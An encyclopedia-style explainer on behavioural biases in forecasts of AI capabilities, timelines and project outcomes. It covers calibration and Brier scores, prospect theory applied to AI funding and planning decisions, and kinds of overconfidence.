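# Behavioural biases in forecasts of AI capabilities, timelines and project outcomes

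## AI forecasts and how to tell a bias from a mistake

Forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) estimate what AI systems will be able to do, when they will do it, and what the projects that build or use them will cost and return. Governments, companies and researchers base expensive decisions on these forecasts, which are often wrong. Some of the errors resemble ones that psychologists know well from other fields. But careful forecasters with sound methods also make mistakes, so an error may have nothing to do with psychology. A bias is an error whose direction was predictable from what the forecaster could have known at the time.

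The study of such errors goes back to the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who argued in the early 1970s that people judge probabilities using mental shortcuts, or heuristics, that usually work well but fail in systematic ways. Their heuristics-and-biases programme and the work that grew out of it described most of the biases suspected in AI forecasts, including overconfidence and the planning fallacy (underestimating how long one's own project will take despite knowing that similar ones ran over). Tversky and Kahneman also proposed prospect theory, an account of how people choose under risk.

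### What people forecast

The simplest AI forecasts predict what score AI systems will reach by a given date. Around the turn of 2025, AI Digest, an online publisher of AI explainers, asked its readers to predict the best scores at the end of that year on five benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for testing AI systems. One of them, Cybench, consists of problems from professional hacking competitions. The best Cybench score at the time was 35%. The median respondent expected it to rise to 62% by the end of the year, but it reached 82%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

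AI systems now reach the maximum score on a benchmark soon after it appears, so METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, also measures a time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that a system completes at a given success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. For most tasks, METR pays specialists to do the task and uses the geometric mean of their successful times as its length. It then runs the AI system six times on every task, fits an S-shaped curve relating the chance of success to task length, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

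A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the system works alone, since AI systems usually finish much faster. The even chance of success is an average across tasks, and the chance on a particular two-hour task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks are also tidier than most paid work. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By November 2026 Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months and the horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours.

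Other forecasts give a date for human-level AI. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed AI researchers about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that the median answer gave HLMI an even chance of arriving by 2047. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, gives a much earlier date for a different milestone. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. This is roughly the point at which a company would sooner fire all its human researchers than give up its AI ones. A full forecast of this kind, called a timeline, is a probability distribution over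 dates, and the single year in headlines is usually its median.

Other forecasts concern a project's duration, cost or payoff. AI Digest's readers forecast payoff when they estimated what the combined annualised revenue (one month's revenue times twelve) of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would be at the end of 2025. Their median estimate was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

People often state plans, targets and promises in the same words as forecasts. A plan lists steps, and its end date tends to assume that each step goes well. A target is a result somebody means to reach, and a public promise is a target that an audience will hold them to. None of these commits the speaker to a probability. In autumn 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that the company aimed to have an automated "research intern" by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March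 2028. He added, "We may totally fail at this goal," according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*.

A company can sensibly pursue a goal it thinks has a 30% chance of success, so failing to meet it does not necessarily mean the company's judgement was poor. OpenAI has since announced that, by its own measurements, it met its September goal of building a research intern. It defines the intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Meeting the goal does not show that Altman forecast well, because he gave no odds.

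### Inside and outside views

A forecaster can start from the details of the case or from similar past cases. A programmer estimating how long a piece of software will take uses the inside view if she adds up the time for each step. She uses the outside view if she looks up how long the last ten similar projects took. Those ten projects are her reference class.

The inside view may partly explain the low forecast for Cybench. Epoch AI read the few dozen explanations that respondents had written and guessed at two causes. Some respondents had focused on how hard the tasks were instead of extending the trends on existing benchmarks. Many had also expected AI companies not to publicise high scores in hacking.

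Extrapolating from past records can also produce errors. Many of the people who underestimated revenue did extrapolate, using a growth rate of two or three times a year, but revenue then grew about 4.8 times. A forecaster who started from the 110-minute horizon of OpenAI's o3 model in spring 2025 and applied the seven-month doubling time would have predicted about twelve hours for November 2026. That is less than half the figure that Kinniment and colleagues reported, though the comparison is rough because they used newer and harder tasks. Extrapolation is harder still for human-level AI, because nobody can say with much authority which past events belong in the reference class.

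### Scoring a forecaster

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Of all the things that a well-calibrated forecaster calls 70% likely, about 70% come about. The Brier score sums up a whole record in one number. For each question, subtract the outcome *o* (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not) from the stated probability *p*, square the difference, and average over all *N* questions:

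Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ (*p* − *o*)²

Lower is better. Zero is perfect, and a person who answers 50% to everything gets 0.25.

Suppose Ana and Ben each answer ten yes-or-no questions and each favour the right answer on eight. Ana gives her favoured answer a probability of 80% every time, and Ben gives his 99%.

| | Cost of each hit | Cost of each miss | Total (8 hits, 2 misses) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
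| Ana, 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | 1.60 | 0.160 |
| Ben, 99% | 0.0001 | 0.9801 | 1.961 | 0.196 |

Ben picked answers as well as Ana but was worse at judging how likely he was to be right. Underconfidence would have hurt his score about as much as overconfidence did. If he had stated 60% every time, he would have scored 0.20. Someone who is right a share *f* of the time and always states probability *p* scores *f*(1 − *f*) + (*p* − *f*)². The second term is zero when *p* equals *f*, so forecasters get the best score by stating their real hit rate.

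A forecaster can be well calibrated while knowing very little. If it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. Poor calibration is sometimes easy to fix. The review *AI forecasting in 2026* describes a correction that uses a fitted curve to map stated probabilities onto past frequencies. It lowered the Brier scores of forecasting bots by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions, a little under half the gap between Ana and Ben, without any new information about the events.

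These methods cannot yet be applied to forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive. The event happens only once and has not happened yet, so, as Sarma and colleagues point out, there are no resolved forecasts to score, and a good record on short, well-specified questions may not carry over.

### Three tests for bias

A single miss shows very little, because an event with a 20% chance still happens one time in five. Adding respondents does not help. AI Digest had 421, but their forecasts of three companies' revenue in one year were all tested against the same outcome. Luck can also explain poor results on a short run of questions. If a forecaster gives 70% on twenty separate questions and only twelve of the events happen, the forecaster looks overconfident, but someone with perfect calibration would do that badly or worse nearly one time in four. If only 120 of 200 events happened, luck would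 be an unlikely explanation.

One test for bias can be applied before outcomes are known. If people give different answers to two questions that mean the same thing, something is wrong with the answers, though the test cannot show which one is at fault. Grace's team asked some researchers about HLMI, which covers every task, and others about full automation of labour, when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than human workers. The median was 2047 for every task and 2116 for every occupation, a 69-year gap between milestones that sound nearly alike. These answers are inconsistent only to the extent that an occupation is a bundle of tasks, and respondents may have read more into the word "occupation". Sarma and colleagues put the shift at ten to fifteen years when only the framing changes and the definition stays the same.

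A bias should also produce errors that lean one way over many outcomes. AI Digest's results are weak evidence of a lean towards caution. Its median forecasts were below the final score on four of five benchmarks, but two of those four were nearly exact, and five tosses of a fair coin split at least that unevenly 37.5% of the time. The benchmark results are also not independent, since one strong new model can raise the scores on all of them.

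Other records are more one-sided, but in opposite directions. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, checked the scenario *AI 2027*, which they had written with others, and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* cites an earlier finding that both experts and superforecasters, people picked for their high accuracy in forecasting tournaments, underestimated progress on three benchmarks. These results are hard to reconcile with a single tendency among people in general to expect too much or too little of AI.

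The remaining test is whether a forecaster's revisions are predictable. If she already uses everything she knows, she cannot predict the average direction of her next revision, because if she could, she should have made it already. Suppose she gives an event a 30% chance. She may think it 60% likely that next month's news will raise her forecast to 40% and 40% likely that it will lower it to 15%, since the weighted average is still 30%. But if she expects her forecast to be 50% on average after the news, she should forecast 50% now.

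AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and in November the group also brought forward its dates for a superhuman AI researcher. Two moves in the same direction count as bias only if someone with August's information could have predicted November's move. Under the group's own models, the speed-up it now infers had less than a 4% chance, so the revision did surprise the group, but that doesn't settle whether it should have. An unbiased forecast also drifts later with each year that passes without human-level AI, because the earliest dates are ruled out.

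### Other explanations of an error

Forecast errors that look like bias may be due to chance, which can be ruled out by checking more outcomes. Missing information, incentives, selection and unequal consequences for different errors can also each push forecasts consistently in one direction, and this pattern will persist however much data is collected.

Missing information explains part of the revenue miss. The survey gave respondents a starting figure of $4.7 billion, based on an out-of-date number for OpenAI, when the true total at the end of 2024 was nearer $6.4 billion. Epoch AI calculated that tripling the better figure gives $19.2 billion, which still leaves most of the gap. Missing information explains more of the November revision. The revision's main evidence was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), from which Lifland and colleagues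 inferred that AI was speeding up the company's progress by a factor of 1.7. METR had seen internal material that outsiders forecasting in August could not take into account, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Incentives can lead people to state forecasts that differ from what they believe, so a misstated forecast may come from someone whose private judgement is sound. Sarma and colleagues note that the firms with the largest investments in AI often make the boldest claims about its arrival. They also note that traders with a stake in the industry may try to move prices on prediction markets, which is easiest on questions about the distant future that few people trade on.

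Selection can skew a group's forecasts without changing how its members reason. AI Digest recruited survey respondents mainly through posts on X and its own newsletter. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030 and nine in ten by 2040, whereas the researchers in Grace's survey forecast 2047. People who think AI is about to transform the world are presumably more willing than others to fill in a survey about it. Researchers are a selected group too, since optimists about a field are more likely to join it.

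Unequal losses are the easiest of these to mistake for bias. Suppose a government must choose a date by which to be ready for human-level AI, and each year of being unready does four times as much harm as each year of being ready too soon. The government minimises its expected loss by choosing the date by which AI has a 1/(1 + 4), or 20%, chance of having arrived. If its probabilities are right, there is an 80% chance that AI will arrive after that date, and an observer who took the date for the government's best guess would think it was biased towards early forecasts.

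## Prospect theory and planning decisions

A government that prepares early for human-level AI may be weighing its costs sensibly, or it may be reacting to risk in a way it would not defend if somebody pointed it out. To tell which, we need a theory of how people choose when they don't know what will happen. The standard one in economics is expected utility theory, in which a person multiplies the utility of each possible outcome (how good or bad it would be for her) by its probability, adds up the products for each option and takes the option with the highest total. In *Prospect Theory*, Kahneman and Tversky (1979) argued that people often do not choose this way, and proposed a different theory.

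### The original choice problems

Their evidence came from asking students and university faculty short questions about imaginary sums of money. The amounts below are in Israeli pounds; a typical Israeli family then took home about 3,000 a month. Ninety-five people answered the first three questions and 72 answered the last two.

| One option | Share choosing it | The other option | Share choosing it |
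|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of winning 4,000 | 20% | Winning 3,000 for certain | 80% |
| 20% chance of winning 4,000 | 65% | 25% chance of winning 3,000 | 35% |
| 80% chance of losing 4,000 | 92% | Losing 3,000 for certain | 8% |
| 0.1% chance of winning 5,000 | 72% | Winning 5 for certain | 28% |
| 0.1% chance of losing 5,000 | 17% | Losing 5 for certain | 83% |

The majority answers to the first two questions are together inconsistent with expected utility theory. Under the theory, anyone who prefers a certain 3,000 to an 80% chance of 4,000 must assign 3,000 more than 80% of the utility of 4,000. Dividing both probabilities by four doesn't change that comparison, so they should also prefer a 25% chance of 3,000 to a 20% chance of 4,000. Most people instead chose the 20% chance of 4,000, and they seem to have put a premium on certainty itself in the first question.

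When the choices involved losses, people avoided certainty instead of preferring it. Nearly everyone gambled to avoid a sure loss of 3,000, although the gamble lost 3,200 on average. The pattern reversed again when the probabilities were very small. Most people then gambled on a large gain, as if buying a lottery ticket, but accepted a small sure loss to avoid a large one, as if buying insurance.

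Kahneman and Tversky used another pair of questions to show how people decide what counts as a loss. They asked one group to imagine that they had just received 1,000, and then to choose between a further 500 for certain and an even chance of a further 1,000. In this group, 84% took the certain 500. Another group imagined receiving 2,000 and chose between losing 500 for certain and an even chance of losing 1,000, and 69% took the gamble. Both groups faced the same choice, between ending up 1,500 richer and an even chance of ending up 1,000 or 2,000 richer. They apparently ignored the gift and judged each option as a gain or loss from their position after receiving it, which is called their reference point.

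Wording alone can move the reference point. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students to choose between two programmes to combat a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. In a group of 152 who read about lives saved, 72% chose to save 200 people for certain over a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. A second group of 155 read about the same programmes in terms of deaths. Either 400 people would die, or there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the certain outcome. Tversky and Kahneman also observed this framing effect in university faculty and physicians.

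### Values and decision weights

Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, measured these tendencies in 25 graduate students from Berkeley and Stanford, who each attended three one-hour sessions. A computer displayed a gamble, such as a 25% chance of winning $150 and a 75% chance of winning $50, next to seven certain amounts, and the student chose between the gamble and each amount. The student then repeated the choices with seven more closely spaced amounts, near the point where they had switched from the gamble to the certain amount. The gamble's cash equivalent for that student was the midpoint between the highest amount they rejected and the lowest they accepted in this second set.

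Two formulas summarise the choices. The first gives the subjective value *v* of gaining or losing an amount *x*, measured from the reference point:

*v*(*x*) = *x*^0.88 for gains

*v*(*x*) = −2.25 × (−*x*)^0.88 for losses

The exponent of 0.88 produces diminishing sensitivity, so the step from $10 to $20 matters more than the step from $110 to $120. The factor of 2.25 expresses loss aversion by making a loss count for more than twice as much as an equal gain.

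The second formula turns a stated probability *p* into a decision weight *w*, which takes the place of the probability when a person adds up the values:

*w*(*p*) = *p*^*c* / (*p*^*c* + (1 − *p*)^*c*)^(1/*c*)

The median fitted value of *c* was 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. If *c* were 1, the weight would equal the probability. The fitted values give these weights:

| Stated probability | Weight for a gain | Weight for a loss |
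|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.132 | 0.111 |
| 10% | 0.186 | 0.170 |
| 50% | 0.421 | 0.454 |
| 90% | 0.712 | 0.775 |
| 95% | 0.793 | 0.850 |

People give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to large ones. For a gamble with several possible losses, the 1992 theory weights cumulative probabilities, so the weight on each loss is the weight given to the probability of a loss at least that bad, minus the weight given to the probability of a worse one. If only one loss is possible, the formula above is enough.

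Together, the two formulas produce what Tversky and Kahneman call the fourfold pattern. The cash equivalents below are medians for gambles with a single prize or loss of $100. The percentages cover all gambles of each type. A low probability is 10% or less, and a high probability is 50% or more.

| | Gains | Losses |
|---|---|---|
| Low probability | A 5% chance of $100 is worth $14. 78% of choices sought risk. | A 5% chance of losing $100 is as bad as losing $8. 80% of choices avoided risk. |
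| High probability | A 95% chance of $100 is worth $78. 88% of choices avoided risk. | A 95% chance of losing $100 is as bad as losing $84. 87% of choices sought risk. |

Twenty-two of the 25 students showed all four tendencies, but individual answers were noisier. When students priced the same gamble again on another day, the correlation across students between their first and second answers averaged only 0.55.

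The students also considered gambles that mixed gains and losses. The median student wanted an even chance of winning $202 to accept an even chance of losing $100. With the fitted parameters, the formulas give $274, so the parameters describe even these students only roughly. They are least reliable for extreme probabilities. Tversky and Kahneman endorse the weighting formula only between 5% and 95%, and say that people may either greatly overweight very small probabilities or ignore them. The formula is therefore a poor basis for predicting how a ministry will treat a one-in-ten-thousand chance of an AI disaster.

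The students received a flat fee whatever they chose, which left open whether real stakes would make people more careful. In response, Tversky and Kahneman cited an experiment by Kachelmeier and Shehata in Beijing, where students could earn about three times their normal monthly income in a session. Even at the highest stakes, the Beijing students priced a 5% chance of a prize at about three times its expected value. More recent work with paid choices, including *Cumulative Prospect Theory in the Laboratory*, has questioned the strength of the evidence for the 1992 model.

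### What a funder would pay to remove a 5% risk

Suppose a foundation has committed $100 million to a computing cluster for AI research. Its advisers see a 5% chance that new chips will make the cluster worthless before anyone uses it. The expected loss is $5 million, and an insurer offers to take over the whole risk for a fee. If the foundation's director chooses as the 1992 students did, the stated 5% gets a decision weight of 0.111. The highest fee *F* she would accept, in millions of dollars, is the one that feels exactly as bad as the risk:

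2.25 × *F*^0.88 = 0.111 × 2.25 × 100^0.88

Loss aversion cancels out because the fee and the possible write-off are both losses. Solving for *F* gives about $8.3 million, two-thirds more than the expected loss. The fee is below $11.1 million because of diminishing sensitivity: a loss of $100 million feels only about 14 times as bad as a loss of $5 million. The result is proportionally close to the $8 the median student would have given up to avoid a 5% chance of losing $100, but a formula based on sums of at most $400 may not apply to a foundation's budget.

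Paying more than the expected loss can be rational. Losing half of its $200 million would badly hurt a foundation, and expected utility theory allows for that. If the utility of the foundation's money rises with the logarithm of the amount, a common textbook assumption, it should pay up to $6.8 million. An outsider who saw only the fee would struggle to tell whether the foundation was being prudent or overweighting the probability of the loss.

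A second offer would distinguish between them. If the risk had been 10% and the insurer could only cut it to 5%, the expected loss would also fall by $5 million.

| Most the foundation would pay | Cut the risk from 5% to zero | Cut the risk from 10% to 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Weighing losses by probability alone | $5.0 million | $5.0 million |
| Expected utility, logarithmic, $200 million in total | $6.8 million | $6.5 million |
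| Prospect theory, 1992 parameters | $8.3 million | $4.2 million |

The prudent foundation pays nearly the same to eliminate a risk as to halve one twice as large. The director who follows prospect theory pays about twice as much to eliminate the smaller risk, and she would underpay for partial protection. This matters for AI planning because few measures eliminate a risk entirely. Monitoring a model for dangerous behaviour, for example, may catch many failures but not all, and she would give it too little money relative to a measure expected to eliminate a smaller risk.

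Tversky and Kahneman found a similar effect of certainty in questions about an epidemic. Most respondents thought a programme with a sure loss of 75 lives was worse than one with an 80% chance of losing 100. But they preferred a 10% chance of losing 75 lives to an 8% chance of losing 100. They also treated an outcome as certain when it was certain only under some condition. When told that there was a 10% chance that the dangerous virus was present, and asked to choose between the original two programmes in case it was, they made the same choice as when the danger was certain. Readers of an AI plan that offers complete protection against one type of failure could make the same mistake if they forget how many other types there are.

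### Decision weights are not forecasts

The director in this example still believes that the risk is 5%. The weight of 0.111 describes how much the risk affects her decision, and the theory does not imply that she would say 11% if asked to bet on how often such clusters become worthless. Inferring her forecast from what she pays for insurance would therefore give the wrong figure.

Prospect theory therefore cannot by itself explain why someone's date for human-level AI is too early or too late. It describes the choices people make once they have probabilities, and a timeline is a set of probabilities. A researcher in Grace's survey gives 2047, while the AI Futures Project expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. The forecasters reached these dates at an earlier stage, when they judged trends and decided which evidence to trust. Tversky and Kahneman themselves treat errors in judging probabilities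 as separate from decision weights.

Prospect theory would not predict a consistent bias towards early or late AI timelines even if forecasters reported their decision weights instead of their beliefs. They would overstate a 5% chance of human-level AI before 2028, but also a 5% chance that it arrives after 2100. The timeline would have fatter tails at both ends, and its median might hardly move. Forecasts that are too early would require a further reason why people inflate the early tail more than the late one, and that reason would explain most of the bias.

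The weights are also hard to apply to AI because the students in 1992 were shown exact odds, and nobody knows the exact odds of an AI breakthrough. Tversky and Kahneman noted that people's willingness to bet also depends on the source of the uncertainty. People often prefer known odds to unknown ones, but will accept vague odds on a subject they feel they know well. An AI researcher and a finance minister who both put a risk at 5% might therefore act on it differently.

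### Cautious choices and optimistic forecasts

The theory is more useful for plans, especially when an organisation makes many of them. Tversky and Kahneman gave 150 people two decisions and asked them to look at both before answering. The first was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of gaining $1,000, and the second was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. As the fourfold pattern would suggest, 84% took the sure gain and 87% gambled on the loss, and 73% did both.

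Combined, the popular pair of options gives a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The opposite pair, which only 3% of people chose, gives a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is better whether they win or lose. When Tversky and Kahneman showed the combined options to another 86 people, all of them chose the better one. The first group had made each decision separately, despite the instructions.

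Kahneman and Lovallo's *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993) traces two opposite errors in organisations to treating each problem as unique. Managers are too timid about each risk when they ignore the other risks their organisation is taking and will take later. They become too optimistic when they take the inside view, forecasting from a plan in which things go well and ignoring how earlier projects turned out, and the same manager can make both errors in one meeting.

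Loss aversion can make managers too timid when they judge projects one at a time. Suppose a company can run ten AI pilot projects, each with an even chance of gaining $2 million or losing $1 million. A manager who weights losses 2.25 times as heavily as gains, and otherwise judges by expected value, rejects each pilot because the $1 million loss counts as $2.25 million, more than the possible gain. Together, the ten pilots have an expected gain of $5 million. If they succeed or fail independently, the company loses money overall only when three or fewer succeed, which happens about 17% of the time. The same manager, weighting losses the same way, would accept all ten as a package.

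Rabin and Bazerman (2019), in *Fretting about Modest Risks Is a Mistake*, warn managers against this kind of caution. They give the example of refusing an even bet to win $1,100 or lose $1,000, which costs little once but a lot if repeated for years. McKinsey's *Overcoming a bias against risk* similarly reports that managers are about as averse to risk on small investments as on large ones, although only the large ones could put the company in financial trouble. It attributes much of the caution over small investments to loss aversion combined with a failure to see each one as part of a portfolio.

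The argument for pooling is weaker for AI projects than for coin tosses. Ten pilots that all depend on the same model, or on the same guess about how fast models will improve, may well fail together. In the extreme case, they are one bet ten times the size, and pooling them provides no protection. A manager who refuses them may be doing so because of this shared risk.

Kahneman described his own experience of the other half, optimism, in McKinsey Quarterly. He was on a team writing a school curriculum on judgement and decision-making, and its members expected to finish in around two years. He asked Seymour, the team's expert on curricula, how similar teams had fared. Seymour estimated that 40% had never finished and that the rest had taken seven to ten years. Seymour had known this when he made his own estimate but had not used it. The project took eight years. One anecdote is weak evidence,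 but it shows that a person can know the outside view and still forecast from the inside view.

Optimism and loss aversion can partly cancel each other. Our loss-averse manager accepts a pilot only if she believes its chance of success is above 53%, whereas a company that wants the highest average return should accept anything above 33%. If a pilot's true chance is 40% and she forecasts accurately, she rejects it and the company forgoes an average of $200,000. If optimism raises her forecast to 55%, she correctly accepts it, even though her forecast is too high. Stronger optimism would do harm, though. If she also forecast 55% for a pilot with a true chance of 25%, she would accept it, at an average cost to the company of $250,000. A company that taught its managers to forecast accurately but still had them judge each pilot separately could therefore end up rejecting good projects that it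 used to approve.

### Experienced professionals and politicians

Students answered most of these questions, but Tversky and Kahneman also gave a version of the certainty problem to a workshop of 156 money managers, who take risky decisions for a living. The managers chose between $25,000 if the Dow Jones index rose by at least 30 points the next day and $75,000 if it rose by more than 35. In one version, both options also paid $25,000 if the index rose by less than 30 or fell, so the first option was certain to pay $25,000. In the other version, neither option paid anything in that case. The extra payment was the same for both options, so it should not have affected the choice. With it, 68% chose the $25,000 option, and without it, 77% chose the $75,000 option. 53% of the managers made both of these choices. Unlike the students' gambles, these had no stated probabilities, which makes them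 a little closer to the decisions people face about AI.

Executives also resemble students in their attitude to losses. Wehrung's *Risk taking over gains and losses* cites several earlier studies in which experienced executives took risks to avoid business losses, provided the losses would not be ruinous.

Researchers have since tested people in government. Banuri, Dercon and Gauri, in *Biased Policy Professionals* (2019), studied staff of the World Bank and Britain's Department for International Development. Describing a policy's outcomes as losses instead of gains changed how much risk they would take, much as it had for the students. Sheffer and colleagues, in *Nonrepresentative Representatives* (2018), gave decision problems to serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel. The framing of the options strongly affected the politicians' choices too. Across all the tests, they were at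 least as prone to such biases as people outside politics, and they were more inclined to stick with a failing course of action after spending money on it.

These experiments give reason to expect that officials will respond to the wording of an AI proposal. A ministry might reject a risky retraining scheme when it is described by the number of jobs it saves, but approve it when it is described by the number of jobs lost without it. However, the experiments used invented problems, which each participant answered quickly and alone. In practice, people who want different outcomes describe the same proposal differently, and an official who hears both descriptions may be harder to sway. Banuri and colleagues found some sign of this, as letting officials discuss a problem seemed to reduce some of their errors.

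### Why an early planning date can be sensible

Officials can also choose an early date without making any of these errors. The earlier example, in which a government should be ready by the 20th percentile of its timeline, used a general rule that takes a few lines to derive.

Let *d* be the date by which a government plans to be ready and let *F*(*d*) be the probability that human-level AI has arrived by then. Each year of being unprepared costs *u*, and each year of preparing too soon costs *e*. Now consider moving the planning date slightly later. If AI has already arrived by *d*, which has probability *F*(*d*), the delay adds to the unprepared period at a rate of *u* per year. If it has not, which has probability 1 − *F*(*d*), the delay saves money at a rate of *e* per year. The expected cost therefore changes at the rate

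*u* × *F*(*d*) − *e* × (1 − *F*(*d*))

While this is negative, the government gains by waiting. As the date moves later, *F*(*d*) rises and so does the whole expression. The cheapest date is where it reaches zero:

*F*(*d*) = *e* / (*u* + *e*)

If a year of being unprepared does nine times as much harm as a year of preparing too soon, the right-hand side is 1/(9 + 1), or 10%, so the best planning date is the 10th percentile of the timeline. A government should plan for the median only if the two harms are equal.

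Suppose a government thinks AI is equally likely to arrive at any time between the start of 2028 and the start of 2048, so its median is 2038 and its 10th percentile is 2030. If each year of premature preparation counts as one unit of loss and each year of late preparation counts as nine, the expected loss is 9 units when planning for 2030 and 25 when planning for 2038.

The distorted weights of prospect theory could make the government move earlier still. In a simple example, officials decide each year whether to be ready for that year alone. They lose one unit if they are ready and AI has not arrived, and nine if they are unready and it has. Officials who weight these losses by their probabilities get ready once the chance that AI has arrived passes 10%. Under the 1992 parameters for losses, they get ready at about 6%, which in this example means early 2029. The unequal losses would then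 account for eight years of the gap between the plan and the median, and the distorted weights for less than one.

An observer who sees only the planning date cannot make this division and would need to ask the officials separately for their timeline and their estimates of the two costs. If they give a median of 2038 and a cost ratio of nine to one, a plan for 2030 follows the rule. But if they give 2030 as their median, the cost of being unprepared does not justify that estimate, because it has no bearing on when AI will arrive.

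The rule also depends on assumptions that may not hold. It treats every year of being unprepared as equally harmful, but the worst harm might come in the first few months. It assumes the date is set once, but a government could start with cheap measures and add expensive ones as the evidence changed. Nobody has measured the cost ratio either, and changing it to four to one moves the best date in the example from 2030 to 2032.

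It also makes the plan depend on the early tail of the timeline, which is harder to judge than the middle. Suppose the officials had the right median, 2038, but were overconfident and put AI's arrival between 2033 and 2043. Their 10th percentile would be 2034. If the wider range was correct, planning for 2034 would have an expected cost of 13 units instead of 9.

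## Overconfidence, anchoring and misjudged growth

The officials who put AI's arrival between 2033 and 2043 had the right median but were too sure of it. People call that overconfidence, but they also use the word for a company that overestimates its research progress or wrongly thinks it is ahead of its rivals. Moore and Healy, in *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (2008), argue that these are different errors and that treating them as one has produced contradictory findings.

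### Three kinds of overconfidence

A student who gets three questions right on a ten-question quiz but believes she got five shows overestimation. If she believes she came top of the class when half the students beat her, she shows overplacement. Overprecision is being too certain, even about a poor result. For example, a hundred students are overprecise if each is 90% sure of having scored below five but twenty of them scored above five.

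Moore and Healy measured all three errors in 82 people at Carnegie Mellon University. Each person took 18 ten-question trivia quizzes, six easy, six medium and six hard, in a mixed order. Before and after each quiz, they gave a probability for every possible score, for themselves and for a randomly chosen earlier participant, and they earned more for accurate probabilities. The table shows what they believed after taking a quiz but before seeing the answers. The last column is the lead they thought they had over the other person, minus their real lead.

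| Quiz | Average score | Average score they thought they got | Believed lead minus real lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8.86 | 8.64 | +0.48 |
| Medium | 5.92 | 5.93 | +0.04 |
| Hard | 0.71 | 1.50 | −1.36 |

On hard quizzes, people overestimated their own scores but thought they had done worse than others. On easy quizzes, they did the reverse. Moore and Healy explain this by people being unsure of their own scores and even less sure of other people's. Suppose a student expects everyone to score about five, but everyone gets nine on an easy quiz. She senses that she did well but allows for a few trick questions, so she guesses eight for herself. She can't tell whether the quiz was easy for everyone or she was lucky with the topics, so she guesses seven for the others. She has underestimated her own score and wrongly believes she beat them. On a hard quiz where everyone gets one, the same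 uncertainty leads her to guess two for herself and three for the others.

This is sensible reasoning. Only someone who already knew how hard the quiz was could predict the direction of her errors. She could not have known, so they don't count as bias. Likewise, an analyst who studies only AI projects that proved unexpectedly hard will find that their plans were too optimistic, even if every planner reasoned well. Moore and Healy claim only that people's guesses tend to fall between what they expected and what they then observe, not that people reason perfectly. They also found no steady improvement over the 18 quizzes, although participants learned the answers and their scores after each one.

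Overestimation and overplacement concern the forecaster's own performance, so they mainly affect companies' forecasts of their own work. A laboratory struggling with a hard research problem would overestimate its progress, but it knows even less about its rivals' difficulties and might overestimate their progress by more. It would then promise results sooner than it could deliver them while fearing that it was behind. With an easy problem, it would be too cautious in forecasting its own results and too confident that it was ahead.

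### Ranges that are too narrow

To measure overprecision, psychologists usually ask people for a number, such as the length of the Nile, and a range they are 90% sure contains it. If people were well calibrated, their ranges would contain the answer 90% of the time, but in the earlier studies that Moore and Healy cite, they did so only 30% to 50% of the time. Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, describe a similar result for 98% ranges, which in most studies missed the answer about 30% of the time instead of 2%. Experienced people made the error too, and rewarding good calibration did not eliminate it.

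Moore and Healy's own participants did better, with 90% ranges that contained the true score 73% of the time overall. The rate was 55% before they saw the quiz and about 85% afterwards, so much of the shortfall came from judging something they knew little about. Their ranges were still informative, because people whose guesses were further off also tended to give wider ranges. Forecasting when human-level AI will arrive is more like guessing a score before seeing the quiz than after.

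These hit rates show roughly how much wider a forecaster's ranges should be. If her errors follow a bell curve and her 90% ranges contain the answer only half the time, the ranges need to be about 2.4 times as wide. A company revenue forecast of $40 billion to $60 billion would become $26 billion to $74 billion. At a hit rate of 30%, the ranges would need to be more than four times as wide.

Overprecision is the most persistent of the three errors. Some ways of asking the question reduce it, but Moore and Healy found none in the literature that made people's ranges too wide, and their theory does not explain why. Overprecision is no reason to expect early or late AI timelines, since a range can be too narrow around any median. But it does affect plans that depend on one end of the range, as the officials' plan did.

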